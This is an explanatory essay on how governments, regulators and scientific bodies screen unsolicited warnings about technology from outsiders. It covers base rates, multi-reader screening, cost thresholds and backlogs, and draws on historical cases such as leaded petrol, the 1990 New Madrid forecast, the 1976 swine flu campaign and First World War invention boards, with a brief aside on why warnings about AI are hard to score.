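# How institutions sort genuine warnings about technology from noise sent by outsiders

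## What an outsider's warning is, and why sorting warnings is hard

Governments, regulatory agencies and scientific bodies often hear from people outside their ranks who believe that a technology or natural hazard threatens serious harm. They receive more of these warnings than they can examine. A few turn out to be right, but officials usually have to choose which warnings to investigate before anyone can know which are right.

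At a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, many experts warned that lead in petrol was likely to damage people's health, but the country went ahead with it. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013) reports that by the mid-1970s leaded petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead, a neurotoxic metal, a year in both the United States and Europe. Iben Browning, a business consultant with no qualifications in seismology, gave a 50 per cent chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann, Johnston and colleagues, 1993) recounts that almost all seismologists rejected his forecast. Missouri homeowners still paid nearly $22 million for extra insurance, and no earthquake came.

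### Outsiders, signals and noise

An outsider is a person or group with no official role in the institution that receives the warning, whatever their expertise. Browning was an outsider to the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal earth-science agency. A Nobel laureate in physics who wrote unprompted to the White House about reactor safety would be an outsider too. An unsolicited warning is a claim that a technology or hazard threatens serious harm, made to an institution that did not ask for it. Answers to a public consultation do not count, because the institution sets the question and the deadline. The sender of an unsolicited warning chooses its timing, addressee and form, and the official who opens it may have no obvious colleague to pass it to.

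Employees who report wrongdoing are a different group, although an engineer who tells a regulator that her company falsified a test is also outside the regulator. She is reporting something her colleagues did, and an investigator can often check her account against documents she points to. The law also treats her differently. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, for example, covers people who learned of a breach through their work. It requires authorities to acknowledge their reports, normally within seven days, and to give feedback within three months, or six in some cases. A chemist who suspects from his own reading that a new additive is toxic seldom has a comparable right to a response.

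Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) brought the terms signal and noise into the study of warning. She was studying why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States, which could read secret Japanese codes. She called a piece of evidence that pointed to the coming attack a signal, and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it noise. Her evidence was intelligence that the state had gathered for itself. Outsiders send whole messages, so in their case a signal is a warning that points to a real danger, and noise is any message that does not, however sincere the sender.

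An official who screens a warning either passes it on or drops it, and the danger is either real or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Passing on a true warning is a hit, and dropping one is a miss. Passing on a false warning is a false alarm, and dropping one is a correct rejection. The same warning can have different outcomes at different institutions. The seismologists who dismissed Browning correctly rejected his warning, while the National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas acted on a false alarm by holding earthquake drills.

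### The path of a warning

An institution handles a warning in six steps. First, it receives the message. Someone then gives the message a first reading, often within minutes, and decides what it is and who, if anyone, should see it. A person with relevant knowledge evaluates the claim. If the claim holds up, that person escalates it, or passes it to someone with the authority to act. The decision-maker then acts, asks for more work or declines. Finally, the institution replies to the sender. The reply is important because it is often the only step the sender sees and their only chance to learn what evidence was missing.

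A warning can be blocked at any of these steps. In *Beyond the binary*, a study of intelligence warnings, Ikani (2025) describes a "warning journey" through many units, each of which could block the warning. Even a correct warning becomes less useful as the time left to mobilise a defence runs out, so it can also arrive too late to be worth much.

Her account of the Russian hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, shows how ordinary the obstacles can be. By the summer of 2015 the FBI knew of the intrusion. In September an agent, Adrian Hawkins, rang the DNC's switchboard, hoping to brief its cybersecurity team. It had none, so the operator put him through to a general help desk. On a later call he reached an employee who doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a short, unalarming memo. A second, stronger warning also failed to reach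 the leadership. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. Hawkins was an outsider to the DNC, but his information was correct. The experts who spoke against leaded petrol in 1925 got further than he did, since they were given a hearing before the decision went against them.

What an institution can do at each step depends on its kind. The table gives the usual pattern, to which there are many exceptions.

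| Step | Executive office (a president's or prime minister's staff) | Regulatory agency | Scientific body (an academy or research institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt and first reading | Generalists sort mail on every subject | Staff know the field and often have a set form or hotline | Letters often go straight to individual scientists |
| Evaluation | Few technical staff, who mostly ask a department or adviser | In-house experts, often with legal power to inspect or demand records | The deepest expertise, but seldom any power to obtain a company's data |
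| Escalation | A short distance to the top, with heavy competition for attention | Up through the ranks to the agency's head | The body has to persuade some other institution |
| Decision | Can direct departments and propose laws or spending | Can make rules, impose penalties or halt an activity within its statute | Can publish a finding or give advice |
| Reply | Often a standard letter | The law sometimes requires an answer | A matter of custom |

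The office with the most power to act therefore tends to be the least able to judge a technical claim, and the body best able to judge it can rarely order anything. Some institutions have a part in both judging and acting. LibreTexts' *A Mix of Science and Astrology* notes that the USGS, which does research, also has a legal duty to advise the president on earthquake prediction. The same chapter describes amateur predictors who complain that the authorities, especially the USGS, ignore them, and who then go directly to the media, so a warning can keep circulating after an institution drops it.

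### Why the historical record misleads

Much of what people believe about ignored warnings comes from collections that start with a disaster and look back for whoever foresaw it. The European Environment Agency published its first volume of such histories in 2001. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in the 2013 sequel, reports that all 14 case studies in the first volume were of missed warnings. The first volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. The sequel's part on health hazards has nine chapters on missed warnings and one on false alarms.

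A collection like this is good evidence of how institutions lose true warnings, but it can't show how often a warning with the same features deserves belief, because nobody writes case studies of warnings that were rightly rejected. The same gap weakens the Cassandra method, a checklist for recognising neglected prophets that two former US officials drew largely from cases in which the prophet had been right. In *Don't let early warnings on innovation arrive too late*, Sutcliffe (2014) concluded from the agency's histories that companies and governments should welcome early warnings. She also asked how to tell "a nutter from an early warning", but left the question open.

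Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms among 88 cases that earlier writers had presented as overreactions. They counted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. On the scale they borrowed from climate assessment, high confidence begins at 67 per cent. Four cases qualified: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. By their reckoning, about a third of the 88 were real risks and another third were still unresolved. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

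The finding is narrower than that conclusion. It excludes alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claimed links between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, and between coffee and pancreatic cancer. A screener needs to know about claims like these. Harmlessness is also hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner themselves point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

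Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier publication of the study on different grounds, arguing that its criteria for a "real" risk were loose enough to admit risks that do not exist. According to Cox, the study treated deliberately cautious upper-bound assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as established causes. If Cox is right, some cases do not belong in the "real" third, though they are not necessarily false alarms. Even if every case were classified correctly, four false alarms in 88 would be a poor guide to the warnings an institution receives, because a warning that ends in regulation has already passed every earlier filter.

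Hindsight also makes past warnings look clearer than they were. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* defines hindsight bias as the tendency to judge an event more predictable, probable and inevitable once it has happened. People who know the outcome find it harder to imagine other possible outcomes, and they trace a single chain of causes back from the result. Wohlstetter had made the point about Pearl Harbor, writing that the signal is clear after the disaster but "before the event it is obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". A UNC course page, *Organizational Culture; PROs and CONs* (2021), assigns the passage to students.

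This problem affects even careful research on outsiders. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found that complaints from outsiders had been neglected in all three. But organisations that suffered no disaster presumably dismissed complaints too, and no inquiry counted those.

The last distortion has the opposite effect, because it hides successful warnings. Ikani quotes the intelligence analyst Mary McCarthy's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they leave time to avert the threat. Researchers could confirm the harm from leaded petrol because countries had burned it for decades, and children's blood lead levels fell quickly once countries phased it out. If American officials had chosen the alcohol additive available in 1925, those measurements would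 not exist, and the experts who warned about lead at the hearing might now be considered scaremongers.

### Why many AI warnings have no score yet

Browning's forecast was unusually easy to score because it named a place, a range of magnitudes and a window of a few days. He gave the earthquake a 50 per cent chance, so one quiet week does not refute the forecast. But he also gave roughly even odds for two other earthquakes at the same time, in Tokyo and on California's Hayward fault, and an associate calculated an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the three would strike. None did, which is stronger evidence against his forecasts. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or larger occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

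Many warnings about advanced AI are less definite. They often concern systems that nobody has built, and they include no date. A decade without a catastrophe does not prove wrong a researcher who put the chance of one at 10 per cent, and there is no long run of similar cases against which to test the figure. Other warnings are that harm will follow unless developers change course. If the developers do change course, we would expect no harm whether the warning was true or empty. The gravest warnings are of human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and if one of these came true, there might be nobody left to learn from it.

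Within days, a competent tester can often settle a narrower claim, such as a report that a named model gives out instructions for making a weapon or that a particular input defeats a safeguard.

Rapid changes in technology also make warnings harder to sort. Hansen and Tickner left the claimed link between mobile phones and brain cancer undecided, partly because most of the research had used analogue phones even though digital ones had become standard. AI models replace one another far faster than phones did, so a finding about one model may say little about the next. The designers of a filter for AI warnings therefore lack a large set of past cases with known answers to tune it on, like the confirmed diagnoses a hospital can use to tune a test. They have to draw on fields where the answers are known, and those lessons may not transfer to AI.

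### Degrees of success

It still makes sense to ask how well people handled a warning when its truth is unknown or is only one part of what went wrong. Ikani argues that people apply the labels "success" and "failure" afterwards, guided by the outcome, and that these labels hide where a process broke down. She replaces them with a five-grade spectrum, from full success to complete failure, and applies it separately to three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether someone understood the threat accurately and in time, the process dimension whether the warning reached people able to act, and the political dimension whether those people were receptive to it. She tried the scheme on three cases, using 23 public records and secondary accounts.

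| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

These failures need different remedies. Better analysts would have done little for the DNC, where the problems were a switchboard and a memo. Before the annexation of Crimea, the channels worked fairly well. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their colleagues in the EU's highest foreign policy forum, but the colleagues discounted them as "Russia hawks". Both men were insiders of the highest rank, so rank does not guarantee that a warning will be believed. Improving one dimension can also worsen another,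 as when analysts simplify a finding to get it through quickly and make it less accurate.

In this scheme, a warning can fully succeed even if nobody prevents the harm. Decision-makers must receive it while it is still useful, be receptive to it, understand what it predicts, and accept that considering a response is their job. Ikani therefore counts the American intelligence warnings of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success in Washington, although the invasion went ahead. The French and German governments disbelieved the same warnings, partly because they remembered the intelligence failure over Iraq. Decision-makers can be receptive without agreeing, so one who dismisses a warning on its substance has still handled it properly, which is the standard most outsiders could reasonably ask for.

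The scheme is a limited guide to outsiders' warnings. Most of the people giving warnings in her cases are officials, the grades rest on one scholar's reading of the record, and all three studies start from something that did happen, as the histories of ignored prophets do. An assessor of an AI warning that nobody can yet score would have to leave much of the analytical column blank. The assessor could still establish whether the warning reached a person able to act on it, how long that took, and whether that person weighed the argument or only who had signed it.

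## The arithmetic of screening rare warnings

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 unsolicited warnings a year and 10 of them are genuine. The base rate, the share of warnings that are genuine, is then one in 1,000. These figures are invented because an institution can rarely know its true base rate.

Suppose one reader screens 10,000 submissions, 10 of which are genuine warnings. She passes on 90 per cent of the genuine warnings (her sensitivity) and 5 per cent of the worthless submissions (her false-alarm rate). That amounts to 9 genuine warnings and about 500 worthless submissions. Her precision, the share of genuine warnings among the submissions she passes on, is therefore 9 in 509, or about 1.8 per cent.

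The reader is good, but she has a very large amount of noise to sort through. If she never missed a genuine warning, her precision would rise only to 2.0 per cent. Halving her false-alarm rate instead would raise it only to 3.5 per cent. The base rate matters most. Her precision would be 15 per cent if the pile held 100 genuine warnings, and 0.2 per cent if it held one.

American security agencies face the same problem when they screen employees with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) weighed the benefit of catching spies against the harm of accusing innocent people. An appendix on the National Academies site considers a workforce in which at most one person in 1,000 is a major security risk. Even on optimistic assumptions about the test, at least hundreds of innocent people would fail it for each spy caught, and agencies could not tell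 them apart by the test result.

### Adding a second reader

Before anyone reads a submission, the odds that it is genuine are 1 to 999. The first reader is 18 times as likely to pass a genuine warning as a worthless one (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so her approval multiplies the odds by 18, to about 1 to 55. A second reader of the same quality, judging independently, multiplies them by 18 again, to about 1 to 3. About 33 submissions remain, of which 8 are genuine. With a third such reader, 85 per cent of the remaining submissions would be genuine, but the three readers together would have rejected almost three of the agency's 10 genuine warnings.

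The second multiplication by 18 is valid only if the two readers make their mistakes independently. They may not if they trained in the same discipline or the second sees the first one's note. Suppose the second reader repeats the first one's verdict in some share of cases and judges the rest independently, with her usual error rates.

| Verdicts repeated | Genuine warnings left | Worthless submissions left | Precision |
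|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 25 | 24% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 72 | 10% |
| 50% | 8.6 | 262 | 3.2% |
| All | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |

If the second reader copies one verdict in 10 from the first, precision falls by more than half. A less accurate reader who judges independently can be more useful. With 80 per cent sensitivity and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, such a reader would leave 7 genuine warnings among 57, a precision of 13 per cent, but would miss one more genuine warning than the more accurate reader who copies a tenth of the time.

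### When an inquiry is worth its cost

A precision of 1.8 per cent sounds hopeless, but whether it is depends on the cost of looking further. Let p be the probability that a warning is true, C the cost of a needless inquiry, and B the net benefit of catching a true warning, after paying for the inquiry. An inquiry gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

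p > C / (B + C).

The rule comes from medicine, where a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. This form shows that only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

Suppose an inquiry costs $20,000 and catching a true warning is worth $10 million. An inquiry is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being true. An unscreened submission has a 0.1 per cent chance, which is too low. One that the first reader has passed has a 1.8 per cent chance, about nine times the threshold. The agency should investigate all 509 that passed, even though about 500 will turn up nothing, because those 500 inquiries cost $10 million and catching the nine true warnings is worth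 $90 million.

Suppose the agency is considering a ban on the suspect product, which would cost $40 million if the warning were false and bring the same $10 million if it were true. The threshold rises to 80 per cent. Approval by two independent readers leaves p at 24 per cent, which is more than enough to justify an inquiry but far too low for a ban.

Pauker and Kassirer, the physicians who developed the rule, built this difference into *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the higher one, she should treat without further tests. She should test only when the probability lies between them, because a test is useful only if its result could change the decision. In an example from the National Academies, a patient's probability of disease is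 98 per cent after an abnormal exercise test and 76 per cent after a normal one, and many physicians would skip the test because disease is likely either way. Similarly, if an agency would do the same thing whatever an inquiry found, B is zero and the inquiry is not worthwhile.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows how much depends on which options officials compare. A new flu strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic had infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one had died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Hansen and Tickner report that the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If a campaign could have prevented all of such a loss, the rule would have favoured it at any probability above about 2 per cent for a pandemic like that of 1957, or 3.5 per cent for one like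 that of 1968. Drastic action can pass the test when it costs little relative to the possible loss, and Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew.

But this calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea, though some experts later said that a few members had considered it during a break and thought distribution would take too long. Compared with stockpiling, vaccinating immediately would prevent only the additional illness that a later start would allow, and its drawbacks included side effects in healthy people. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had the injection before the authorities suspended the campaign over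 a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

### When anyone can claim enormous stakes

As B grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so senders can lower it by describing a greater danger. A sender who claims that $10 trillion is at stake lowers the threshold for a $20,000 inquiry to two in a billion. Such a claim is easy to write. If every sender made it, all 10,000 submissions would qualify, and the agency would have to spend $200 million a year on inquiries, nearly all of them needless. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined stranger who asks for money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price.

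One reply is that the probability of a claim depends on its size. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the medical threshold holds only if probabilities and outcomes are independent. They are concerned with diseases that doctors define by the outcome a treatment is meant to prevent. With warnings, the dependence arises because anyone can easily exaggerate. If a claim a thousand times larger is also a thousand times less likely to be true, pB stays the same and the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. But nobody has measured how fast p falls as claims grow, and an official who assumes that it always falls fast enough will dismiss a genuine warning of catastrophe along with all the others.

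A fixed budget is a stronger defence. An agency that can pay for only 500 inquiries has to rank submissions, and if every sender claims the same enormous stakes, the ranking depends only on the probability and the cost of checking. The agency can also ignore the sender's figure for B and estimate it from what it knows about the hazard. With either method, the agency still has reason to investigate a grave danger at a low probability, as long as it has some reason of its own to think the danger grave.

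Enormous stakes are a stronger argument for a short inquiry than for drastic action, which can also do enormous harm. The National Academies point out that the case for erring on the side of caution assumes that caution has no significant opportunity costs and that regulators can remove a suspected hazard without creating significant new risks. Both assumptions nearly hold for a short inquiry, but probably neither holds for a ban on a widely used medicine.

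### Requiring two approvals or accepting either one

So far the second reader has seen only what the first one passed. An agency could instead give her what the first reader rejected, so that a warning needs only one reader's approval. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985; journal version 1986) compares these arrangements for organisations that choose projects. It calls the first a hierarchy, in which a project needs the approval of two bureaus in turn, and the second a polyarchy, in which a project rejected by one firm can still go ahead if another accepts it.

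Let q be the probability that a single screen accepts a given project. If the screens judge independently, a hierarchy accepts it with probability q². A polyarchy rejects it only if both screens do, so it accepts with probability 1 − (1 − q)². In the example, q is 0.9 for a genuine warning, so a hierarchy accepts it with probability 0.81 and a polyarchy with probability 0.99. For a worthless submission, q is 0.05, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.0025 and 0.0975.

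| Arrangement | Readings needed | Genuine warnings passed | Worthless submissions passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 10,000 | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Both must approve (hierarchy) | 10,509 | 8.1 | 25 | 24% |
| Either can approve (polyarchy) | 19,492 | 9.9 | 974 | 1.0% |
| Two of three must approve | 20,951 | 9.7 | 72 | 12% |

The hierarchy and the polyarchy differ only in how they treat submissions that get one approval and one rejection. Sah and Stiglitz show that the choice between them therefore depends on whether these mixed cases are worth accepting on average. If good and bad projects were equally common and mattered equally, the polyarchy would be better, because readers like those in the example are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. At a base rate of one in 1,000, however, the mixed cases are 1.8 genuine warnings and 949 worthless submissions.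 Each has a 0.19 per cent chance of being genuine, just under the 0.2 per cent threshold for a $20,000 inquiry, so the hierarchy is better. The polyarchy would be better if catching a true warning were worth $20 million.

These results treat the screeners' error rates as fixed. When Sah and Stiglitz let screeners choose how strict to be, a firm in a polyarchy was stricter than a bureau in a hierarchy. Nobody would recheck what the firm accepted, and some of the projects reaching it had already been rejected by another firm. In a simple case with equal gains and losses, the polyarchy then did better when fewer than half the projects were good, the opposite of what the results with fixed error rates had suggested. An outsider who writes to several agencies creates a polyarchy, and each agency has a reason to be stricter if it suspects that others have already rejected the warning.

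Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees and weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost. In the example, requiring approval from two of three readers keeps almost every genuine warning and passes on only 72 worthless ones. But it needs about twice as many readings as the hierarchy, even if the third reader sees only cases where the first two disagree.

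### Delay and backlog

Delays can grow long even when a team has enough staff to handle every case. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and the average wait from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ) years, where λ is the number of cases arriving in a year and μ is the number the team could finish. The first reader in the example sends on 509 cases a year. If the team could investigate 600, the average wait would be four days. With capacity for 520 it is 33 days, and with capacity for 512 it is four months. Cutting capacity from 600 to 520 keeps the team busy 98 per cent of the time instead of 85 per cent, but makes the average wait about eight times as long.

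When more warnings arrive than staff can investigate, the backlog keeps growing. A team that can investigate only 400 of the 509 cases each year falls behind by 109 a year. After five years 545 cases are waiting, or 16 months of work. Leaving a warning in the queue has much the same effect as rejecting it. If staff take cases in an order unrelated to merit, they reach about seven of the nine genuine warnings each year, and the system's sensitivity drops from 90 to 71 per cent. Taking the oldest case first may be worse, because after five years every new warning waits 16 months, and one about a danger six months away is investigated too late to be useful.

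A backlog can also reverse the ranking of screening arrangements. The polyarchy passes on 984 submissions a year, including 9.9 genuine warnings. A team that can investigate 600 a year would reach only 6 of the genuine ones, because the false ones would use up its time. Under the hierarchy, the same team would investigate all 33 submissions passed on and catch 8 genuine warnings.

The US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws in software, ran into this problem. Its staff used to aim to analyse every reported flaw, adding details such as a severity score. NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the catalogue, said that submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and that those in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. It now analyses only flaws that meet set criteria and lists the rest as "lowest priority". Infosecurity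 Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth, who said of the volume of reports at a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there". These reports are more standardised than most outsiders' warnings. Still, publishing the rule has an advantage over leaving reports in a queue without explanation, because senders can see that a report will wait and can take it elsewhere.

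### How often past warnings were false

Evidence on how often warnings prove false comes almost entirely from warnings that had already attracted attention. The best-known study is still Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged overreactions, first published as a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books supplied most of the cases.

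They judged each case by looking first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and finally at individual papers. When expert bodies disagreed, they usually declined to call the case a false positive. Of the 88 cases, they classed 28 as real risks and 32 as unresolved. In 11 others, no regulator had acted on the alarm. In seven, critics had considered only part of the risk, and in six, the dispute was about a trade-off between two risks. The remaining four were the false positives.

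The share of false positives in the review depends heavily on how the unresolved cases turn out. Of the 32 cases with a verdict, 4 were false positives, or one in eight. If all 32 unresolved risks proved harmless, the share would be 36 of 64, more than half.

Cox called the project an excellent idea but complained that its criteria for a "real" risk were loose. He found that it had classed risks as real because, among other reasons, a company had contaminated its own product, scientists knew of no safe level of exposure, or children were assumed to swallow contaminated soil. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they printed the full list so that others could try.

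Critics of regulation had put these examples forward, so the list should contain many false positives, and finding only four is some evidence that they are rare. But the list included global warming, the destruction of the ozone layer, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, so the review partly measured how well the critics chose their examples. Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators make few false positives because their procedures already guard against them.

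Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied a less biased sample, according to the review in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. An earlier researcher had collected 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. With decades of further evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid.

That is a precision of 58 per cent, but only among warnings that had become national news. If one in 1,000 of the original warnings had been valid, reaching 58 per cent would have taken more filtering than the two independent readers in the example could provide. Publicity probably contributed little of that filtering. Mazur found that warnings which sources or journalists had pushed hard for coverage were just as likely to be valid as those the media treated routinely. On that evidence, an official who gives priority to the loudest warnings leaves the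 odds of picking a valid one about the same.

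## First reading: how boards cut down mail from the public

Institutions seldom publish counts of the warnings that outsiders send them. A few have counted the inventions that the public sent in, and these counts are the best available record of how a first reading works on real mail. Inventions differ from warnings in that an inventor proposes a device, while a person giving a warning reports a danger and may have no remedy to suggest. The boards described here also encouraged people to write in. Still, they faced a similar problem, because they received thousands of technical claims from strangers, few of which were useful, and had too few experts to study them all.

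### The Naval Consulting Board

In the summer of 1915, after a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, the US Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, asked the inventor Thomas Edison to head a board of civilian inventors and engineers. Until then the Navy had sent the public's ideas to its technical bureaus, which Daniels thought were too busy with routine work to give every promising idea enough attention. In *Naval Consulting Board of the United States* (1920), Lloyd Scott, formerly an Army liaison officer to the board, describes a "tidal wave" of inventions when the country entered the war in April 1917. At its busiest that year, the board's office handled about 600 letters in a day. If its three junior examiners did all the first reading, each had 200 letters to read, or less than two and a half minutes per letter in an eight-hour day.

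The junior examiners passed anything that seemed to have the slightest merit to senior examiners, who sent the best to the chairman of the board's committee on the relevant subject. The chairman collected comments from the members, held a meeting and wrote a report. If the committee wanted money for a test, the chairman had to answer questions from the full board, which then voted. One or more members ran the test, and if it went well the board sent the device to the Navy bureau that might use it.

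By Scott's count, the board and the Navy Department received 110,000 submissions from the public. About 110 were good enough for the committees, and one went into production. The Army's Inventions Section received 25,000 and found 25 of value. Both sets of examiners were far stricter than the reader in the earlier example, who forwarded 5 per cent of even the worthless submissions.

These figures are rough. Scott admits there were no statistics on how many submissions reached the committees, and the rate of one in 1,000 is an estimate. The count of one device in production is also questionable, since his list of worthwhile submissions includes an illuminating flare that the Navy reportedly ordered in large numbers. He mentions no attempt to search the rejected submissions for good ideas, so nobody can work out what share of the good ideas the examiners caught.

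### Why most of the mail was useless

The board's staff analysed a sample of the mail. About 1 per cent of the letters were "apparently from crazy persons". About three-quarters were amateur attempts by people who knew little about the subject and had done no experiments. The other quarter had some merit, but 16 per cent of the sample was old or no better than existing equipment, 7 per cent was impractical, and 2 per cent consisted of Army inventions and unfinished work. By these figures, the sample contained no new devices the Navy could use, which is unsurprising for a modest sample if only one submission in 1,000 was any good. About 57 per cent of the letters came with a poor sketch or none, which was a quick clue to their quality. Polished machine-written text can now hide such clues.

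Many of the writers were reacting to the news. After a well-publicised sinking, the examiners would predict a rise in suggestions for protecting ships with nets and plates, and the rise came within days. Mail that arrives in waves causes longer queues than the same yearly amount arriving at random.

Some of the examiners' reasons for rejecting inventions would be wrong for warnings. Scott complains that inventors named a goal everyone already shared, such as stopping torpedoes, without showing how to reach it. But a letter reporting an unnoticed weakness in a ship's hull would be worth reading even if its author had no idea how to fix it. The examiners could also safely reject a proposal for a device that already existed, but an official who receives a warning about a known danger should first find out whether anyone is dealing with it.

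### Two ideas that survived

W. Guy Ruggles proposed the device that went into production, a trainer for pilots. The student was strapped into a seat inside three nested rings, which electric motors turned in any direction to prepare him for spins and dives. Ruggles had already failed to convince many other people of the idea. In January 1918 the board's secretary, Thomas Robins, brought it to the board, which made Robins a committee of one with power to develop it. The machine was ready for inspection by July, the Navy used it before the armistice in November, and the Army ordered 15.

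The board's clearest success was an idea that others had turned down, and a single member with authority to act handled it in place of a full committee. The machine still took six months to build, even though Ruggles had already partly finished one. An idea that arrived in the summer of 1918 had little chance of reaching production before the war ended, however good it was, so the date of the armistice partly explains why only one idea did.

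The other idea was of a kind that the examiners had learned to distrust. Hundreds of people suggested nets or plates to shield ships from torpedoes, usually without knowing how much these would slow a ship or make it harder to steer. Experts had assumed that towing them was impracticable. In the autumn of 1917 S. Davis Robins submitted a design for steel plates that hung from booms and kept themselves upright in the water. The board tested one full-sized plate, which stayed vertical, and its committee estimated that a full set would slow a ten-knot ship by no more than one knot. This was the one plate design that the board thought worth more money, and an examiner who rejected every plate on sight would have missed it. The war ended before anyone could run full-scale trials, so nobody knows whether the design would have worked at sea.

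### Why France kept more

France's inventions commission kept 1,958 of the 44,976 proposals it received between August 1914 and November 1918, or about 4 per cent. From late 1915 it sent 35,313 proposals to a new inventions office. Specialists there worked out 781 of these, or 2.2 per cent, in enough detail for immediate use and passed them to the technical bureaus. That share was about 22 times the share that reached the American board's committees.

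Scott attributes the difference to the people who wrote in. France had long kept a large standing army and its own arms factories, so he was not surprised that its inventors sent better material. This is plausible, but he also mentions that the French had good facilities for study and experiment, while the American board had no laboratory and relied on commercial firms or its members' own workshops. That could also explain the difference, because easier testing makes it worthwhile to keep less promising ideas. The countries may also have counted different things, since a proposal that a French specialist had worked out on paper was still some way from production.

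The British government had similar trouble with its mail. In June 1915 a minister praised his department's "amazing and praiseworthy patience" with a "multitude of suggestions", many of them "wholly valueless", according to Hansard (1915), the record of parliamentary debates. The Board of Invention and Research had received about 53,000 proposals by July 1918, but Scott found no figures on how many the government adopted. The board eventually gave the public's suggestions lower priority than research on problems it had chosen itself.

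### The Energy-Related Inventions Program

A later American program kept better records and ran long enough to follow what happened to the inventions it chose. Under a 1974 law, anyone could send an energy invention to the National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for a free evaluation. The agency recommended the best to the Department of Energy, which gave grants for most of them. NIST's *Energy Department to Evaluate Promising Energy Technologies*, a 1998 announcement, gives the totals for the agency's 22 years of screening.

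| Step | Inventions entering | Inventions passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance for evaluation | 33,430 | 15,948 | 48% |
| Evaluation | 15,948 | 1,709 | 11% |
| Final recommendation | 1,709 | 741 | 43% |
| All steps | 33,430 | 741 | 2.2% |

*A Comparison Group Analysis of DOE's Energy-Related Inventions Program* (Brown, Curlee and colleagues, 1993) describes a program that rejected more than half of its submissions before evaluating them. The program dropped submissions that had nothing to do with energy, gave too little technical detail, had an obvious flaw or only proposed to invent something later. Technical experts then reviewed the rest one after another, and a staff engineer weighed their opinions. Most rejections at this stage were for lack of any advantage over competing products. The few submissions that passed went through an in-depth study, in which the evaluators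 could ask the inventor for more information.

Brown, Morell and colleagues (1987), in *Evaluation of the Energy-Related Inventions Program*, add that the first expert could point out technical issues for the second to examine. This focused the second review better but took away some of the independence that makes a second reading valuable.

By September 1993 the agency had recommended 609 inventions. At least 144 of them, or 24 per cent, had reached the market by the end of 1994, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The energy-related inventions program* (1996). Their sales came to $961 million, while the program had cost $124 million. The figure of more than 500 inventions in the 1998 announcement is probably the number that received support, not the number that reached the market. The 24 per cent is not a pure test of the agency's judgement, because the inventions it chose also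 got money, advice and a government endorsement.

### Did the program reject good inventions?

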